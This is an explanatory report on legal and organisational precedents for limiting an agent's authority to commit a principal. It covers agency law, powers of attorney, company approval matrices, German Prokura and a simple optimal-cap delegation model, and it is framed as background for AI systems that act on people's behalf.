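# Human precedents for limiting an agent's authority to act and commit

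## What it means to authorize someone to act for you

People and organizations often have someone else sign, spend, trade, negotiate or give orders on their behalf. A company's buyer places orders that the company must pay for, a daughter with a power of attorney sells her father's house, and a diplomat signs a text for a government. The *principal* is the person or organization being represented. The *agent* is the person who deals with others on the principal's behalf, and the *mandate* is the full set of instructions and limits the agent works under. Most mandates have limits because an agent with the power to commit the principal could agree to a bad bargain.

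Lawyers in the English-speaking world call the rules on this subject agency law. Judges made most of them case by case, and American courts commonly look them up in the *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. The Institute's Restatements don't have the force of statutes, but courts rely on them heavily. Deborah DeMott of Duke University, who led the drafting of this Restatement, writes in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that the rules differ little from state to state.

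Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, an agency exists when one person (the principal) shows assent to another person (the agent) acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The agent does not have to be paid. The two usually do not need a written document either, unless the law requires a signed writing for the transaction itself, as it commonly does for land.

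The principal's control has to continue after the agent starts work, so setting limits in advance does not by itself make the other party an agent. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) discusses customers who named their own price for a hotel room on Priceline and later sued because the company had found cheaper rooms and kept the difference. They argued that Priceline was their agent and owed them loyalty. The court disagreed because customers had no further say in how Priceline filled a bid once they had submitted it.

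An *AI delegate* is an AI system that buys, trades, negotiates or otherwise deals with others for a principal. It does work that an agent might do, though according to Kleinberger (2011) a computer program "cannot be an agent" in the legal sense. "Agent" used alone means a human being.

### What the owner told the manager

Suppose a shop owner tells her manager to buy stock as needed, but to place no order above $5,000. He signs one for $8,000. Does she have to pay the supplier, and what does he owe her?

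*Actual authority* is what the principal has permitted. Under section 2.01, the manager has it if, when he signs, he reasonably believes from what the owner has said or done toward him that she wants him to sign. His authority is *express* where she gave permission explicitly, as she did for stock orders up to $5,000. *Implied* authority covers what she did not spell out. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) reprints, extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", so he can agree on a delivery date or pay the carrier without asking her first.

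Delegation would hardly work without such a rule, since nobody can write complete instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who asks an agent to send a document overnight, for at most $100, so that it arrives by 10 a.m., but doesn't name a courier. If one service costs $95 and another $75, an agent who has doubts about the cheaper one can reasonably pick the more expensive one. Such choices within the mandate are the agent's *discretion*. This discretion has limits. In an example from Open Casebook, a boss gives an assistant five dollars for a cup of coffee, and the assistant buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the boss's account. The assistant probably had no authority to buy the machine, even though it would supply coffee.

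The $8,000 order is outside the manager's actual authority on any ordinary reading, though unusual facts could change that. If he had signed three orders over the limit since the spring, and the owner had seen the invoices and did not object, her silence would bear on what he could reasonably think she wanted. A limit that a principal never enforces may cease to be a limit. It may also be unclear whether the $5,000 includes tax and delivery. If the manager knows which she meant, that meaning governs. If he does not, the test is how a reasonable person in his position would read the instruction, given that his job is to serve her interests.

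Two American nursing-home cases in Open Casebook show how closely courts can read a grant of authority. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), a son who had signed medical papers for his mother for years also signed the papers for her admission to a home, including an optional agreement to arbitrate any later dispute. Nebraska's Supreme Court held that she had authorized him to sign what the home required for admission, but not to give up her right to a jury trial. In *Northern Health Facilities v. Batz* (2014), a blind man told a nurse that his wife should sign for him, then stayed in the room while she signed all the papers, including an arbitration agreement. A federal court in Pennsylvania found that she had express authority to sign that agreement.

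### What the supplier could reasonably believe

The supplier was not there when the owner set the limit. It is dealing with a man she put in charge of a shop, and he is ordering the kind of goods the shop sells.

The American Law Institute, in section 2.03, defines *apparent authority* as the power to affect a principal's legal relations with a third party who reasonably believes that the actor has authority, provided the belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. By making him manager, the owner gave suppliers a reason to think he could order stock. The order binds her unless $8,000 is an unusual amount for a shop of that size. DeMott explains that limits a principal sets privately do not bind third parties who are unaware of them, so the owner's private limit does not help her.

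Without this rule, business would be slow and expensive for everyone but the owner. Suppliers would have to make inquiries before each sale, and Singapore Law Watch notes that those dealing with a company might have to ask for a formal resolution. The rule may seem hard on the owner, but she can protect herself by writing to her suppliers.

Suppose she does tell this supplier, in January, that the manager may not order more than $5,000 at a time. In June the manager, wrongly believing that she has since raised the limit, assures the supplier that she has and signs for $8,000. He has no apparent authority to do so, because the supplier has heard only the $5,000 limit from the owner. An agent cannot enlarge his own authority by claiming to have more. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency "can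 never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) allows for a principal who makes the agent the sole point of contact with the third party, but there too the principal's own choice creates the appearance of authority.

The nursing home in *Koricic* lost on this ground as well, because the mother had stayed in her room and had said nothing to the staff to suggest that her son could waive her access to the courts.

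Apparent authority can also outlast the job. If the owner dismisses the manager on Monday and he orders from the supplier on Tuesday, she may have to honor the order. Under section 3.11, his apparent authority ends only when the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that he is still authorized to act for her.

So an order can bind the owner even if it breaches her instructions. DeMott and Tan distinguish between the inward-looking and outward-looking consequences of agency. The principal's instructions determine the agent's position with the principal, but whether the principal has to perform may depend on what the outsider could reasonably believe. An order can also be authorized when the outsider has little proof of it. If the owner had really approved the $8,000 order by telephone in June, the manager would have had actual authority and the order would bind the owner, but the supplier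 might struggle to prove it with only the January letter in its files.

### When the owner accepts the order afterwards

If the supplier had the letter and the owner never raised the limit, the owner can refuse the $8,000 order, or accept it if she likes the goods.

A principal who accepts an unauthorized act makes it binding, as if the agent had held actual authority from the start. This report calls this *adoption after the fact*. Lawyers call it ratification, but we avoid that word because diplomats and unions use it for the approval of a negotiated text by the state, legislature or members whose consent it needs. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the Restatement's rule, section 4.01, in a note on a lawsuit over an advertising text message. The plaintiff argued that five defendants had adopted the sending of the message. The court held that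 they could not have, because the sender had neither been their agent nor claimed to be.

The owner must know the material facts and must accept this particular order. DeMott, in *Ratification*, gives the example of a lawyer who settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and absconded with the money. The client then collected $25,000 from a state bar fund for such victims. The insurer argued that by taking the fund's money, the client had accepted the settlement. The court would not draw that conclusion without more facts, since the fund's paperwork did not say that taking the money would have that effect. Conduct can still be enough. If the owner knows how the goods came to her and puts them on the shelves, she will have trouble denying that she accepted them. She normally cannot keep $5,000 worth and send back the rest, because most legal systems do not let a principal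 hold a third party to only part of a bargain.

This power favors the owner, and DeMott compares it to an option. If wholesale prices rise after the manager signs, the owner can adopt the order, and if they fall, she can decline it and buy elsewhere. Meanwhile, the supplier may have turned other customers away. American law lets the supplier withdraw at any time before she adopts. English law does not, because her adoption takes effect from the day the manager signed, which was before the withdrawal. Under German law, the supplier can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal.

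### What the manager owes, and to whom

If the owner refuses the order, the supplier can seek compensation from the manager. A person who makes a contract in someone else's name implicitly promises to have the power to do so, and must compensate the other side if that proves false. Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority* explains this implied warranty under section 6.10 of the Restatement (Third) and notes that good faith is no defense. The manager is therefore liable for the supplier's loss even after honestly believing that the owner had raised the limit.

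It is less clear that the manager owes the supplier anything in the original story, where the supplier had never heard of a limit. According to Singapore Law Watch, an agent is liable to the third party whenever he goes beyond his actual authority. The older American wording, which a Florida District Court of Appeal (1970) quoted, covers only an agent who has "no power to bind" the principal, so it excludes the manager, whose apparent authority gave him that power. The narrower rule seems better, since a supplier that can hold the owner to the contract has lost nothing through the manager's lack of permission.

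In that case the manager is accountable to the owner. Under the duty of obedience in Section 8.09, an agent must stay within actual authority and comply with the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who breaches this duty must compensate the principal for any resulting loss, even if the breach was an honest mistake. The loss may differ from the $3,000 by which the manager exceeded his limit. The owner may lose nothing if the extra stock sells at the usual margin, or most of what she paid if it spoils. If she adopts the order afterward, she generally releases him from liability, unless she adopted it only to avoid a greater loss.

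The owner can also change the instructions whenever she likes. She could cut the limit to $2,000, and the manager would have to comply even if his contract guaranteed him a $5,000 limit, though she might owe him damages.

An agent who stays under the limit can still breach the duty of care. Section 8.08 requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, so a $4,000 order can be a breach if the manager didn't check whether the storeroom was already full. An agent who claims special expertise must meet the standard of agents who have it.

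The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests the agent serves. The manager may not take $200 from the supplier for placing an order, and DeMott notes that an agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal cannot show harm. He also may not buy from a wholesale business that he owns on the side, compete with the shop while he works for it, or use the owner's property or confidential information for his own ends. The owner can consent to any of this, but section 8.06 requires more for that consent than for ordinary authority. He must deal with her in good faith and disclose the material facts, and her consent must concern a specific transaction or a type of transaction that she could expect. The instruction "buy whatever the shop needs" therefore does not permit him to buy from himself, even though it authorizes hundreds of orders from strangers.

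### Handing the job on

An agent who hands authority to another agent, which is called *sub-delegation*, needs a basis for it in the principal's consent. In section 3.15, the American Law Institute allows an agent to appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. A manager going on holiday, for example, needs such authority to appoint his assistant as a subagent to place the orders. The owner agreed to let the manager commit her money, presumably because she trusted his judgment, and each further delegation adds someone she did not choose who can bind her. Consent may be implied, as when a client hires a brokerage firm knowing that individual employees will execute the trades. The agent who appointed the subagent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, and the subagent owes duties to both of them.

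### Ways of limiting authority

Principals use a fairly small stock of limits, and usually combine several:

- By subject, the owner can let the manager buy stock but not sign a lease.
- A limit on amount, or *cap*, sets a ceiling on each transaction or on the running total.
- With a time limit, the authority lapses on a set date or when a task is complete.
- A limit by counterparty restricts the agent to dealing with certain people or firms.
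- Prior approval obliges the agent to pass some decisions up to the principal or a more senior person before committing, a step known as *escalation*.
- Later ratification leaves the agent free to negotiate a text, which binds nobody until the members, legislature or state approves it.
- Under review, the principal examines what the agent has done, usually too late to escape a binding contract but in time to recover a loss or tighten the mandate.

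## Powers of attorney: general authority and powers that must be named

A power of attorney authorizes an agent to act in the principal's place. People often sign one to prepare for a time when they can't check on the agent or change the agent's instructions, as the shop owner could with her manager, because of dementia or a stroke, for instance. The document's limits may therefore have to hold when nobody is supervising the agent.

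Each US state has its own law on powers of attorney. Many of these laws are based on the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers whom state governments appoint to draft statutes that any state can adopt, usually with changes. The Act covers money and property. Section 103 excludes powers to make health-care decisions, which other state laws cover.

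### General, limited, durable and springing powers

A power of attorney can be general or limited. The Act sorts ordinary business into thirteen subjects, including real estate, stocks and bonds, banking, insurance, lawsuits, retirement plans and taxes, and defines what an agent may do under each. A principal can grant all thirteen or only some. Hook and Johnson (2009) write in *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act* that a principal can create a general power with one sentence granting the agent authority to do everything the principal could do. A limited power might cover only the closing documents for the sale of one house in another town.

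Under the older common law, a power of attorney lapsed when the principal lost mental capacity, which is when many families most need it. In 1954, Virginia became the first state to let principals specify in the document that the power would continue. A power that survives incapacity is called *durable*. The 2006 Act makes every power durable unless the document provides otherwise, because the drafters assumed that most people would prefer an agent they chose to a guardian appointed by a court.

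A *springing* power begins only on a stated date or event, commonly the principal's incapacity. The principal can name the person who decides whether that event has happened. Otherwise, a doctor or psychologist can certify that the principal is impaired, and a lawyer, judge or official can certify that the principal is missing, detained or unable to return to the country. The drafters were lukewarm about springing powers because they thought an agent who can be trusted with a power later can be trusted with it now. In a 2002 survey of lawyers, 61% said their clients preferred immediate powers, while 23% said their clients preferred springing ones. A springing power protects the principal from an agent who starts too early, but the family has to obtain a certificate before the agent can pay a bill.

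A power of attorney does not expire with age unless the document sets an end date. It ends when the principal dies or revokes it, and an agent who is married to the principal normally loses authority when either spouse files for divorce. An agent who acts in good faith without knowing of the death or revocation still binds the principal or the estate.

### What general authority leaves out

General authority is very broad. An agent who has it can sell or mortgage the principal's house, trade commodity futures and settle a lawsuit. Section 201(a) nevertheless withholds eight kinds of act unless the document expressly names them:

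- making a gift;
- creating, changing or ending a trust that operates during the principal's lifetime;
- creating or changing survivorship rights, by which one joint owner takes the whole asset when the other dies;
- creating or changing a beneficiary designation, such as the name on a life insurance policy;
- delegating the agent's authority to someone else;
- giving up the principal's right to a survivor's annuity or pension benefit;
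- using powers the principal holds as a fiduciary, for example as trustee for someone else;
- refusing property, such as an inheritance (states may leave this one out).

In this report, a *specific grant* is a permission that the agent has only if the document names it, however broad the document's general wording. Practitioners call the powers that require a specific grant "hot powers".

In the official comments, NCCUSL explains that these acts endanger the principal's property or estate plan (the arrangements for who inherits what). The rule doesn't depend on the amount involved. An agent with general authority may sell a house for $600,000 but have no authority to give away $50 of the proceeds, because a sale at a fair price leaves the principal with money in place of the house, while a gift leaves nothing. Changing the beneficiary of a life insurance policy costs the principal nothing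 while alive, so the change may be discovered only after the principal has died and can no longer correct it.

Delegation fits this explanation less well. Its place on the list follows the general rule that an agent needs the principal's consent to appoint another agent. The agent can still hire a lawyer, an accountant or an investment manager without a specific grant.

Courts had reached different results on such acts when the document did not mention them. In *Casey v. Commissioner* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a durable power of attorney did not authorize a woman's agent to make gifts. Her estate could have taken the gifts back, so it owed tax on them. But in *Jones v. Brandt* (2007), Virginia's Supreme Court allowed an agent to change the beneficiary of a certificate of deposit although the document did not expressly permit it. A specific-grant rule settles both questions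 in advance.

Virginia's legislature chose a different rule for gifts. It had responded to *Casey* with a statute that lets an agent with general authority make gifts in line with the principal's own history of giving, and it kept that rule in its 2009 version of the Act. The rule suits a family in which the grandparents have always given money at Christmas, but someone has to establish that history, and a bank asked to make the payment is badly placed to do so.

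An agent's power to make gifts is limited even when the document names it. Under section 217, the default cap for each recipient is the annual exclusion from federal gift tax, the amount a person can give someone each year before the gift counts for that tax. The cap doubles if the principal is married and the spouse agrees to treat the gift as coming from both of them. The principal can raise or lower the cap in the document. There is no cap on the total across recipients, but each gift must fit the principal's objectives if the agent knows them. Otherwise, it must be in the principal's best interest, considering the size of the estate, future care costs, taxes, eligibility for public benefits and past giving.

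Section 201(b) also limits self-dealing. Unless the document permits it, an agent may not use any of these powers to benefit himself or someone he is legally obliged to support. The rule exempts the principal's ancestors, spouse and descendants, so it restricts a niece or a neighbor but not a son. The drafters wanted a wife, for example, to be able to continue the couple's yearly gifts to the family. They also acknowledged that most agents are relatives who may own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit. The rule therefore does not cover many of the agents with the strongest temptation to benefit themselves, and the principal must rely on their general duties of good faith and loyalty.

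Requiring a specific grant protects principals only if they notice what they are granting. The Act's optional form has a warning above the hot powers and a separate line to initial for each. Hook and Johnson report that elder-law attorneys in Virginia still expected many older people who filled in the form without a lawyer to check every box. They recommended taking the hot powers off the form, so that anyone who wanted to grant them would have to write them in. They based their prediction on experience and had no data on how people fill in the form.

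States can also add powers to the list. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), in force since July 2024, requires a specific grant before an agent can access the content of the principal's electronic communications or exercise authority over foreign financial accounts.

### A daughter, a care home and a grandson

Suppose a father gives his daughter general authority over all thirteen subjects but initials none of the hot powers. He now has advanced dementia. She wants to sell some of his shares, pay his care home and give $30,000 to his grandson.

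She may sell the shares, because authority over stocks and bonds includes selling them. But if she knows that his will leaves his shares in one company to her brother, she must try to preserve that plan as far as his own interests allow, so she should look first at his other holdings. If she does sell those shares, under Virginia law her brother would receive the net sale price instead, unless the will or the power of attorney provides otherwise.

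She may also pay the care home. Her banking authority lets her withdraw the money, and her authority over "personal and family maintenance" covers his living costs and care. This power of attorney does not let her consent to his medical treatment there, though state law may allow her to do so as his next of kin.

She may not make the gift, even if she is certain he would have wanted it. If he had initialed the line for gifts, she could give up to the cap. If the exclusion that year were $20,000, she could give the grandson $20,000 and would have to leave the other $10,000 for the following year. If her mother were alive and agreed to share the gift, the cap would be $40,000 and she could give the whole sum at once. Either way, she would first have to consider whether her father might need the money for his own care.

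The answer changes if the grandson is at college and his grandfather has been paying the fees. Family maintenance covers people the principal has customarily supported, and it includes their education. Section 213 makes this authority independent of the power to make gifts and its cap. The daughter could then pay a $30,000 tuition bill under her general authority, though she could not give her nephew the same amount to start a business. Her authority to pay the tuition depends on her father's past payments, so she would be wise to keep the old bank statements. Unless the document excuses her, she must also keep a record of every transaction she makes for him.

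### How a bank checks her authority

A company's signing authority may appear in a public register, but a family's power of attorney usually does not. When a daughter presents one at a bank, the clerk has to rely on the document and her word.

If the father signed before a notary, which lawyers call *acknowledging* the document, the law presumes that his signature is genuine. A power of attorney can be valid without acknowledgment, but the Act's rules for outsiders apply only to acknowledged ones. Under section 119, a bank that accepts such a document in good faith may treat it as valid, still in force and properly used, unless it actually knows otherwise. Good faith means honesty, and the bank need not investigate. The bank is treated as knowing only what the employee handling the transaction knows. If the father had told another branch that he was revoking the power, the bank would still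 be protected if the clerk handling the transaction had not heard.

The bank may ask the daughter to certify facts under penalty of perjury, such as that her father is alive and has not revoked the power. It may also ask for an English translation, or for a lawyer's opinion on a legal question, and rely on what it receives.

Section 119 goes further than apparent authority, which has to rest on something the principal said or did, because it can protect a bank that honestly accepts a forged document the father never saw. Virginia's courts had taken the opposite view, that anyone dealing with an agent did so at their own risk. NCCUSL moved the risk to the principal because a power of attorney that banks won't accept is no substitute for guardianship. Hook and Johnson concede that banks may check less carefully as a result and that forgeries may increase. They cite a search by the Ohio State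 Bar Association that found only four court cases about forged powers, though such a search misses any forgery that never reached a court.

A written limit gives only partial protection. A clerk who has read the document can see that it includes no power to make gifts, but can't tell from a $30,000 transfer alone whether the money is a gift to the grandson or support for his studies.

### Refusals and abuse

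Before the Act, banks often turned agents away. In the 2002 survey, which drew 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions, 63% of the lawyers who responded reported occasional difficulty getting powers of attorney accepted and 17% reported frequent difficulty. The survey did not measure the share of documents that banks refused, and because it predates the Act, it cannot show whether the Act's remedy has worked.

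Section 120 provides that remedy. A bank has seven business days to accept an acknowledged power or ask for a certification, translation or legal opinion. If it asks for one, it has five business days after receiving it to accept the power. It may not insist on its own form. If it refuses without a valid reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs of the case. States can choose a narrower version that covers only the standard statutory form and military powers of attorney.

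The valid reasons for refusing a power of attorney are broad. A bank may refuse if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or does not cover the transaction, even if it never asked the agent for a certification. It may also refuse if it has reported suspected abuse to adult protective services, or knows that someone else has. Hook and Johnson add that in Virginia a bank can write into its account agreement that it need not accept powers of attorney at all, and they advise clients to ask about this. A family that discovers such a clause only after the father has lost capacity can do little about it.

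Much less is known about abuse by agents. Linda Whitton, who led the drafting, told Hook and Johnson that abuse seemed slight compared with the number of powers in legitimate use. She said it typically involved a valid document or one obtained under duress, and rarely a forgery. She based this on the drafting committee's research and many anecdotes, which are weak evidence of how common abuse is.

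The Act's disclosure rules make an estimate harder. An agent has to show the accounts only if a court orders it or if the request comes from the principal, a guardian or other fiduciary, a protective agency or, after the principal's death, the estate's representative. The drafters kept this list short to protect the principal's financial privacy. If a father with advanced dementia has named one daughter as his agent, he cannot ask for the accounts, and his other children have no right to demand them. They can, however, petition a court to review their sister's conduct, as can his caregiver, his likely heirs and the bank. According to the official comments, such a petition may often be the only way to detect and stop abuse of an incapacitated person. An agent who has broken the rules must restore the property to the value it would otherwise have had.

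### How well agents know what the principal wants

An honest agent can still misjudge what the principal would want. Section 114 requires the agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. Most of the evidence on whether people know what someone else would want comes from medicine, where relatives often have to decide for patients who can no longer make their own decisions.

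In the usual experiment, researchers give patients a hypothetical case, such as being in a coma after a stroke with little chance of recovery, and ask whether they would want doctors to restart their heart. They separately ask each patient's surrogate, the person who would decide for them, to predict the answer. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help either. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds a breakdown from the same review: surrogates were right 79% of the time about cases involving the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time about those involving dementia.

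Later work doesn't change the overall picture, but it makes the finding about discussion less certain. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 papers and found that accuracy varied widely. In one study of 300 pairs, surrogates who had talked with the patient in detail had nearly twice the odds of a correct prediction. In another, of 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less likely to be unsure but did not reduce their chance of being wrong.

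Confidence is an unreliable guide to whether people know their partners' wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with the partners' own answers. More than 80% felt they knew those wishes rather well or very well, but the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. Some of the errors reflect strict marking, since many questions had four possible answers and only an exact match counted. When the researchers checked only whether people had correctly judged a matter as important or unimportant to their partner, the average score rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of 11, so partners tend to know whether something matters to each other better than they know how much. People who felt more confident were also somewhat more accurate.

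None of these studies concerned money, so their percentages cannot be applied to gifts or inheritances. They do give a reason to doubt a daughter's certainty that her father "would have wanted" the gift, and to ask him while he can still answer. An agent cannot always fall back on the person's best interest either. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that many medical choices have no single best option, so the right one depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

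A simple rule can predict patients' treatment choices about as accurately as their relatives can. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) built one from surveys of the American public. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise decline it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and relatives in 78.4%. Those scenarios were probably easier than average, and the rule ignored everything particular to the patient. The researchers expected a version with more personal data to be more accurate than relatives. They did not conclude that it should replace them, because patients may care just as much about who makes the decision.

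## Company signing rules and approval matrices

A company with hundreds of employees has to decide in advance who may commit its money. Many companies do this with an *approval matrix*, a table showing who must approve each type of commitment at each amount. Suppose the shop owner's business has grown into a chain of forty stores and uses this one:

| Commitment | Up to $5,000 | $5,001 to $50,000 | $50,001 to $250,000 | Over $250,000 |
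|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and services within the budget | Store manager | Regional manager | Operations director and finance director | Board |
| Stock and services outside the budget | Regional manager | Finance director | Finance director and chief executive | Board |
| Leases and loans | Finance director | Finance director and chief executive | Board | Board |

A store manager can order $4,000 of stock without asking anyone, but cannot take out a loan of any size. Where the table names two people, both must sign, which companies call a *dual signature*. The chain also practices *separation of duties*, which means splitting a transaction so that no one person controls all of it. Nobody may approve their own request, and whoever approves a purchase may not release the payment.

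### One contract, from request to payment

A regional manager wants to hire a firm to maintain the refrigerators in her stores for $4,000 a month over three years. The monthly fee is below even a store manager's approval cap, but the company applies its caps to the full commitment of $144,000 so that employees can't avoid them by splitting large contracts into small payments. The regional manager's cap is $50,000, so she has to escalate the request. Even a $40,000 contract would need someone else's approval, because she is the one requesting it.

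An accountant then checks the budget, which allows $40,000 a year for this work. The contract costs $48,000 a year, so the second row of the table applies and the finance director and the chief executive must decide. The finance director reads the draft and finds that it renews for another three years unless the company cancels in time. With the renewal, the company could owe $288,000, which only the board can approve. She asks the regional manager to have the clause removed, and once the supplier agrees, she and the chief executive sign.

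When a supplier's first invoice arrives, a store manager confirms that the supplier did the work, and a clerk who had no part in choosing the supplier releases the money. A regional manager who wanted to pay an invented supplier would have to enlist or fool several colleagues.

These checks take time, and the stores keep their unreliable refrigerators while they wait. The people at the top of the matrix also know less about refrigerators than the regional manager. When the chief executive is on holiday, a deputy can sign only if the company has authorized this sub-delegation.

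### Why the matrix may not protect the company

Suppose the regional manager skips these steps and signs the contract herself. The maintenance firm has probably never seen the matrix. If regional managers in similar chains commonly sign such contracts, her position gives her apparent authority, and the company has to honor the contract. To guard against this, the company can print on its order forms that any contract above $50,000 needs two signatures from head office.

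A job title can also give its holder actual authority. Walker Morris' *Directors' actual and apparent authority to bind company* explains that an English managing director has implied authority to do whatever falls within the usual scope of that office, without any formal grant.

In *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856), an English court had to decide whether a lender could assume that a company had given the internal approval a loan required. Two directors had signed a £2,000 bond to secure their company's borrowing from the bank. The company's deed of settlement, its founding document, allowed such borrowing if the shareholders approved it by resolution. When the bank sued, the company argued that the shareholders had never properly done so. The court found for the bank. Outsiders had to read the deed, which was public, but the bank could not see what had happened at a shareholders' meeting,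 so Chief Justice Jervis held that it had "a right to infer the fact of a resolution". Lawyers call this the *Turquand rule* or the indoor management rule. It would not have helped the bank if the deed had prohibited borrowing altogether.

Section 40 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorize others to do so, as free of any limit in its constitution. The outsider has no duty to ask about such limits, and anyone who alleges bad faith has to prove it. Knowing that the constitution forbids an act is not bad faith by itself. Shareholders can ask a court to stop the directors from exceeding their powers, but not once the company has a legal obligation to perform. The directors may still have to compensate the company for exceeding their powers. Section 41 sets stricter rules for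 transactions between the company and its directors or their associates.

An approval matrix is usually a policy that the board or management can change, not part of the constitution, which for this purpose includes shareholder resolutions and agreements among shareholders. Most of the people it restricts are employees far below the board. The ordinary rules of actual and apparent authority, rather than section 40, therefore determine whether the regional manager's signature binds the chain. Oddly, a supplier may be able to enforce a contract that it knows breaches the published constitution, but it cannot claim to have believed that the regional manager could sign alone if it has read the unpublished matrix.

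### A German authority with a fixed scope

German law offers businesses a standard form of authority called *Prokura*. The company's owner or legal representative grants it expressly to an individual, called a *Prokurist*, who signs with the letters "ppa." According to *Authorizations in Germany*, a guide from the Hamburg chamber of commerce (IHK), a Prokurist can carry out every kind of transaction that a commercial business involves. A Prokurist cannot appoint another Prokurist.

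The statute refers to "a commercial business", not "the owner's business". Beck (2016), in *Zur Funktionsweise der Prokura als handelsrechtliche Vollmacht*, illustrates the difference with a Prokurist at a wholesale butcher's who orders 100 lawnmowers because the offer is good. The order binds the company because some businesses need lawnmowers. The Prokurist then tries to add gardening to the company's registered purpose so that it can use the machines. The registry refuses because the law reserves such fundamental decisions for the owners. A Prokurist also needs a specific grant of authority to sell or mortgage land, but not to buy it or rent it out.

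The owner can tell a Prokurist to buy only meat, or to spend no more than €5,000, and can claim damages if the Prokurist disobeys. These limits have no effect on outsiders, even those who know about them. A letter like the one the shop owner sent her supplier would therefore not protect a German owner. Beck reads this rule as applying even to limits that the owner has agreed with the trading partner. IHK Bonn's *Die Vertretung im Handelsrecht* states that a contract is valid even if the partner knew of the internal restriction.

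Universität Siegen's *Die Prokura* lists exceptions for dishonesty: collusion between the Prokurist and the outsider, and deliberate abuse that the outsider knew of or should have noticed. A supplier who has merely heard of a €5,000 cap can therefore enforce an €8,000 order, while one who can see that the Prokurist is deliberately harming the business may not be able to. It could be hard to tell which case applies to a particular supplier.

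The owner must enter the Prokura in the public commercial register, though the grant takes effect even before registration. If the owner dismisses a Prokurist and forgets to delete the entry, a customer who doesn't know of the dismissal can still rely on the entry.

The register can show that a Prokurist needs a second signature, but it cannot show a cap on the Prokurist's spending, because the law does not allow a cap that would bind outsiders. An owner can grant a *joint Prokura*, under which the holder can bind the business only together with another authorized person. Lexmea's *§ 53 HGB* sets out the duty to register it as joint. IHK gives the example of an inexperienced employee who may sign only with a senior colleague, while the senior colleague may sign alone. The owner can also limit a Prokura to one branch under certain conditions.

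For buyers and regional managers, a German company can use a lesser authority than Prokura, the *Handlungsvollmacht*. It covers what is normal in that kind of business, but section 54 of the *German Commercial Code* (Trans-Lex) requires a specific grant for loans, lawsuits and sales of land. Other limits bind outsiders who knew or should have known of them, so a company could make its limits bind suppliers by sending them a letter. A company that wants its approval matrix to bind outsiders should therefore grant Prokura sparingly.

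Ireland has a partly similar system. Its *Companies Act 2014* treats the board and any "registered person" as authorized to exercise any of the company's powers, whatever the company's constitution says, with some exceptions.

The German rule saves suppliers the work of checking, and a supplier with a register extract has much less to argue about than one who must show what regional managers usually sign. In return, the owner bears more risk. That seems a reasonable trade for a few trusted senior people, because the owner, not the supplier, chose them, but a poor one for forty store managers.

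### Where to set a cap

Economists have studied the simpler question of how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström set out the basic problem in the late 1970s. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyzes a general version in which the principal cannot reward or fine the agent for particular decisions and can only choose which decisions to permit. The agent then picks the permitted decision they prefer.

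Suppose the right amount for a regional manager to spend is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 means $100,000. Only she knows θ. She always wants to spend θ + b, where b is a small positive amount. The company's loss is the square of the gap between what she spends and θ, so one large error adds more to the loss than several small errors with the same total.

If the company lets her spend freely, she overspends by b every time and the loss is b². If it gives her no discretion, its best option is to fix spending at ½, which gives an average loss of 1/12 (about 0.083).

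Now let the company set a cap, c. She spends θ + b if that is within the cap, and otherwise spends c. The cap restricts her whenever θ is greater than c − b, so the expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1.

The first term covers the cases in which she gets what she wants, and the integral covers those in which she hits the cap. Working out the integral gives

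L(c) = b²c − (2/3)b³ + (1 − c)³/3.

As the cap c rises, the expected loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This rate is negative when c is below 1 − b and positive when c is above it, so the best cap is 1 − b, which gives an expected loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

With b = 0.1, she wants to overspend by $10,000, and the best cap is $90,000. The cap restricts her only when the right amount is above $80,000. In those cases the right amount averages $90,000, so the company spends too much about as often as too little. When the right amount is below $80,000, she still overspends by $10,000.

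| Bias (b) | Best cap | Loss under the cap | Loss with free choice | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

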